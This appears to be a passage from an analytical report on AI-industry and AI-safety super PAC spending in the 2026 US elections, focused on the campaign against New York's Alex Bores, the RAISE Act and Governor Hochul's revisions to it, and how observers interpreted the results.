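These totals are approximate. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million, slightly more than the later figure for the whole industry side. FEC data also leave out committees for state races, including Meta's. The $44.4 million includes groups that Gage calls populist, such as Guardrails Alliance, which draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders come from Democratic politics. These groups object mainly to who controls AI and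 want to make the industry's money a political liability.

The contest Mowshowitz imagined, with $200 million holding off $1 billion, never took place. The industry spent far less than $1 billion, and the defenders spent more than the attackers, so the results can't show whether a heavily outspent fund could neutralise attacks. Bores, the target of the best-known attack, lost in New York despite money from the safety side.

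CNBC reported that by the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. White has warned that backing near-certain winners inflates win rates like these, as it did Fairshake's.

The general election was a harder test. Gage's account gives these results:

| Group | Whom it backed or opposed | Result |
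|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Republicans in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina | All three lost |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Won |
| Public First | Four Democrats in House races | All four won |
| Public First | Five Republicans | Four lost; Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed ten candidates, one of them targeted by both groups | All ten lost |

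Party affiliation explains many of the results in the table. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates whom the populist groups opposed were Republicans. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the national swing can't explain. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by the safety network's Public First, though Moskowitz also had the swing in his favour.

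Some of the spending on losing candidates also looks more successful when primaries are counted separately. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in Alabama's Republican primary, according to White, and he won the nomination before losing in November. Leading the Future likewise spent its $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in her North Carolina primary, and Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election.

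Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, quoted Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), published the day after the vote, was nearly as positive. Hashim wrote that industry PACs had fallen flat while safety PACs "won big", and that members of Congress would now fear the industry's money less. His description of the industry PACs is fair if he meant competitive races. "Won big" is accurate for the Democratic half of Public First's programme and the populist groups, but not for Public First's Republicans, who mattered to a network built on support from both parties.

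His point that losing the most visible races makes the industry's threat to end careers harder to believe is more relevant to the original argument. Hashim thought AI had not decided most people's votes, so politicians could come to doubt that threat even if the rival money had changed few results. He expected a strong federal AI bill to pass in early 2027. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election and said that "2028 will show who actually cares".

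## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a second-term member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target because of a state bill he had sponsored. Bores had a master's degree in computer science and had worked in tech for nearly a decade, including at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the US military.

### The RAISE Act as passed

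The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The act applied to developers of "frontier models". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A smaller model also counted if its developer trained it using a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation, and spent more than $5 million on computing.

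These developers had to publish a safety plan before releasing a frontier model, follow the plan, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. They also could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

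Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act* and called it "centrally a transparency bill". Most of the duties it imposed concerned transparency, but it also banned risky releases.

### A champion in Congress

In October 2025 Bores announced he would run for Congress in NY-12, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Mowshowitz endorsed him in *AI #139*, arguing that many good bills fail because no member will help write them and fight for them, and that the RAISE Act would not have existed without Bores. He thought the best argument against the act was that Congress should pass such laws instead of the states, and Bores was now trying to get to Congress.

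Mowshowitz told readers that NY-12 was his district. It is so Democratic that the race would not affect the balance between the parties. Bores had raised $1.2 million in his first 15 hours as a candidate, but Mowshowitz wrote that donations "remain highly useful". He also reminded readers that political donations are public.

Mowshowitz was less enthusiastic about Scott Wiener, who was running for the House in San Francisco, than about Bores. Wiener's campaign listed nine issues and more than 20 bills he had written, and none of them concerned AI. Mowshowitz liked his record on housing and transport, but doubted that he would be as useful on AI in Congress, because he had been so "oppositional" in federal politics. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called both Bores and Wiener "AI safety champions" in its opening.

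Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* (2026) noted in February that one member can introduce a bill in the House, but passing it takes 218 votes. Veronica Irwin wrote that Bores might struggle to win over that many members, let alone the leadership, for a bill that "still has teeth".

### The first target

Bores later wrote in The Nation that he heard the news by phone on 16 November 2025, while he and his wife were preparing to celebrate their anniversary. According to Bores (2026), the network first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million.

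The network publicly announced its campaign on 17 November. Moffatt and Vlasto said that ideology and politics lay behind Bores's bills, which they thought would "handcuff" the country in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025), a repost of CNBC's report. They called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win. Their argument was mostly against state AI laws in general and would have applied to almost any AI bill Bores might have written.

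Bores answered that if the backers were afraid of regulation by someone who knew the industry, "they are telling on themselves". By the end of the morning he was using the attack to raise money. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against big tech companies, congratulated him on being chosen as a target.

The super PAC network announced its first candidate advertisements in December. One opposed Bores and the other supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House in Texas. CNN reported that both were part of a seven-figure campaign that the super PAC network called its "opening phase". Gober appears to have won his primary, because CNBC's *What AI companies want* later named only one defeated candidate that the super PACs had backed, Jesse Jackson Jr.

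### Why Mowshowitz thought the attacks might backfire

Mowshowitz discussed the choice of Bores that same week in *AI #143*. He expected the network to copy the crypto industry and flood the district with ads unrelated to AI, as a warning to other politicians. He also saw "a huge potential Streisand Effect", in which trying to suppress something draws more attention to it.

Much of the argument came from people he quoted. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that a candidate might gain with most voters if they learned that the industry would spend $100 million to stop him. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thought AI might differ from crypto. He argued that Fairshake's campaign had worked because crypto was "low-salience; most people didn't care". He said people did care about AI, because they had heard about chatbots behaving romantically towards children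 and about suicides in which ChatGPT apparently played a role, and because they worried about their jobs. He accepted that AI was also doing great things, but thought the public noticed its scientific benefits less.

If he was right, the AI industry faced a problem that Fairshake did not have. Voters might take the candidate's side if they learned that AI money had paid for an advertisement attacking him, whereas they would probably not have cared about crypto money.

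Mowshowitz also noted that the field was crowded and that New York City had just elected the left-wing Zohran Mamdani as mayor. He thought Bores could tell voters that the AI lobby was attacking him over "sensible transparency regulations". Mowshowitz considered the fight promising if Bores had substantial resources, which the attack itself would help him raise. He also repeated his point that diminishing returns would limit what the industry could buy.

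But dislike of AI doesn't necessarily decide votes, and Bores's main opponents campaigned on other issues, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY Democrat*. One of them, Assembly member Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters angry with the AI industry didn't have to choose Bores. Mowshowitz didn't discuss the other candidates' positions on AI.

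The network's first advertisement against Bores also differed from his prediction, because it attacked the RAISE Act directly, for "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By February, however, the network had spent $1 million on an advertisement about his past work at Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). This was much closer to the crypto method. The subject was an odd choice, since one of the network's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

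### Transformer's reporting and Governor Hochul's rewrite

Transformer covered the campaign only briefly at first. Its weekly briefing of 21 November, *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round*, quoted the network and Bores in a short item near the end, without analysis. Hashim's main story that week was the new push for preemption in Congress. He wrote that the threat of the super PAC "could well change people's votes", though he still thought the push would probably fail.

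In December, Transformer covered the spending and the bill more closely. It reported that Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, had spent $118,350 against Bores in a single week, about 1% of the $10 million the network had threatened to spend.

On 11 December, Issie Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into…* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace the entire bill with the text of SB 53, which California had enacted that year. Lapowsky cited two people who had seen Hochul's edits. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported the same thing that day from its own sources.

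Under Hochul's text, the main duties would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a company could build a very powerful model without facing them until it earned that much. The text also dropped the ban on risky releases and the clause on knowledge distillation, which the sponsors had included to cover companies like China's DeepSeek. Developers already had to follow SB 53 in California, so a New York copy of that law would mainly have let New York's attorney general punish violations too. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill.

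Hochul and the sponsors then reached a compromise, and she signed the bill on 19 December. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains the procedure, in which the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the agreed changes. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new state office to monitor AI.

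| | As passed in June | Hochul's proposal | As signed in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, once there is evidence of increased risk | Only after harm has occurred | Within 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Publish before releasing a model | Publish and review every year | Publish, but not necessarily before release |

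The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), called the law "nation-leading" and a win over millions of dollars in lobbying. The American Prospect reported that people saw the changes as a major victory for the AI industry. The Prospect's description fits the text better, because City & State (2025) found that the final version used California's law as its base, "with just a handful of changes to strengthen it". Still, Bores could fairly say he had got a governor to sign an AI safety law a week after President Trump issued an executive order threatening states that passed such laws.

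### Whether the advertisements influenced Hochul

One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Lapowsky noted that the advertisements had started that week, many months before the primary, and suggested that the network might also have been trying to influence Hochul's decision. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations did not affect the governor's decisions. In a later article on the network's consultants, Hashim reported that the news about Hochul came "shortly after the ads began running", but did not say that one caused the other.

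The order of events is weak evidence that the advertisements prompted Hochul's proposal. She had to sign or veto the bill by 20 December, so any proposal from her was likely to arrive at about that time anyway. Before the advertisements ran, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that sources expected negotiations to start in earnest within weeks.

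Hochul was also under pressure from another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, which had spent more than $300,000 in 2025 opposing AI regulation in New York, and from Trump, who had announced his executive order that week. By copying a law already in force in California, she could at least avoid adding to the patchwork of state laws he complained about. Sources told the Prospect that she had left the bill on her desk to extract as much as possible from both sides. Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign.

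According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had wanted, which doesn't fit an explanation based on ordinary lobbying. Something else may have influenced her, but it could as easily have been the executive order as the super PAC. None of these reports contains a first-hand account from her office linking the rewrite to the advertisements. Transformer nevertheless wrote in February that the act had been weakened "apparently at the behest of" the network's wealthy donors, which was more than its December reporting had established.

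### The race from February to June

Bores made AI central to his campaign. In February he published an eight-point plan that would apply the RAISE Act's original requirements nationally and tax large AI companies to pay for an "AI dividend". He told Transformer that the attack advertisements ran so often that he saw them on the television in his neighbourhood deli.

Three quarters of the donations to Bores came from outside New York State, many of them from wealthy AI safety advocates. This complicated the argument that voters would punish outside money, since he depended on it too.

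Dream NYC ran the first super PAC advertisements for Bores in early February. Its only donor through the end of 2025 was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, and it soon faced questions about whether it was illegally coordinating with the Bores campaign. Public First's Democratic super PAC added $450,000 that month, when the attacks on Bores had already cost $1.1 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen later started another super PAC, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, Michigan Public reported. Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, but its own advertisements had begun about two months before Dream NYC's.

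In early March the two sides gave Transformer polls that disagreed about almost everything. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* (2026) reported these figures, along with some from a poll for another candidate, the anti-Trump lawyer George Conway:

| Who paid for the poll | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | George Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
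| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| George Conway's campaign | 11% | not reported | 25% | not reported |

Transformer concluded that it was "still very unclear" what effect, if any, the advertisements were having. All three polls came from groups with an interest in the result, and even in Public First's poll, Bores led by only one point. Prediction markets strongly favoured Lasher, though he had only 6% in the network's poll.

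Lasher, who had strong local backing, including Nadler's, won the primary on 23 June, in line with the market odds. Bores came a close second in a field of five. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, while groups favouring tougher AI rules had spent more than $18 million on advertisements for him. Most of the money on both sides came after early March, when the totals were about $1.95 million and $600,000.

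### Why observers disagree about the result

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had taken him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". But Bores also had seven months of campaigning and the $18 million behind him. Some of that money was a response to the attacks, so Calvin could reasonably count it as part of the backlash. The backlash would then have come partly from donors, not only from the voters Ó hÉigeartaigh had described.

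Attack ads could still have kept Bores from winning the seat. The race was close enough that a backlash could have lifted him into second place while the Palantir ad lost him the last few thousand votes he needed. Before the vote, The New Republic suggested that his work for Palantir might put some voters off, but also that they might just prefer a policy wonk like Lasher.

The industry gained little on policy from Bores's defeat, whatever caused it. Lasher also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wants a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

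The network had also wanted to warn other politicians. Irwin had predicted in February that if Bores lost, other Democrats would be more afraid of regulating AI. After the primary, Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed very afraid of the network, and Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Both men had wanted Bores to win. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress replied that people only need to spin when they don't succeed.

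The network's behaviour is better evidence than either side's comments. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against him. It still backed candidates, though, and two days after the primary it announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona.
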